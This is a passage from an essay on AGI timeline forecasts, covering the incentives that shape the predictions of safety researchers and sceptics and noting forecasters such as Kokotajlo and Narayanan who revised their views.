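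Safety researchers have different incentives, but these also favour early dates. Early dates make their work seem urgent, which helps with funding, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to enter the field. But not all safety researchers defend early dates. Redwood Research, a safety organization, published *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis of Anthropic's forecast.

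Sceptics can gain from being the person journalists call for an opposing view, and their reputations suffer if they change their minds. They also benefit from how people score predictions. Someone who predicts every January that general AI won't arrive that year will be right every year except one, however badly they misjudge the technology. Their record is therefore almost no help in estimating when general AI will arrive.

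None of these incentives shows that a forecast is wrong, but a forecaster who changes position against their own interest deserves extra attention. Kokotajlo became famous for the early date in *AI 2027*, then moved to a later one in the following months. Narayanan, best known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, now says self-improvement is achievable in the lab.
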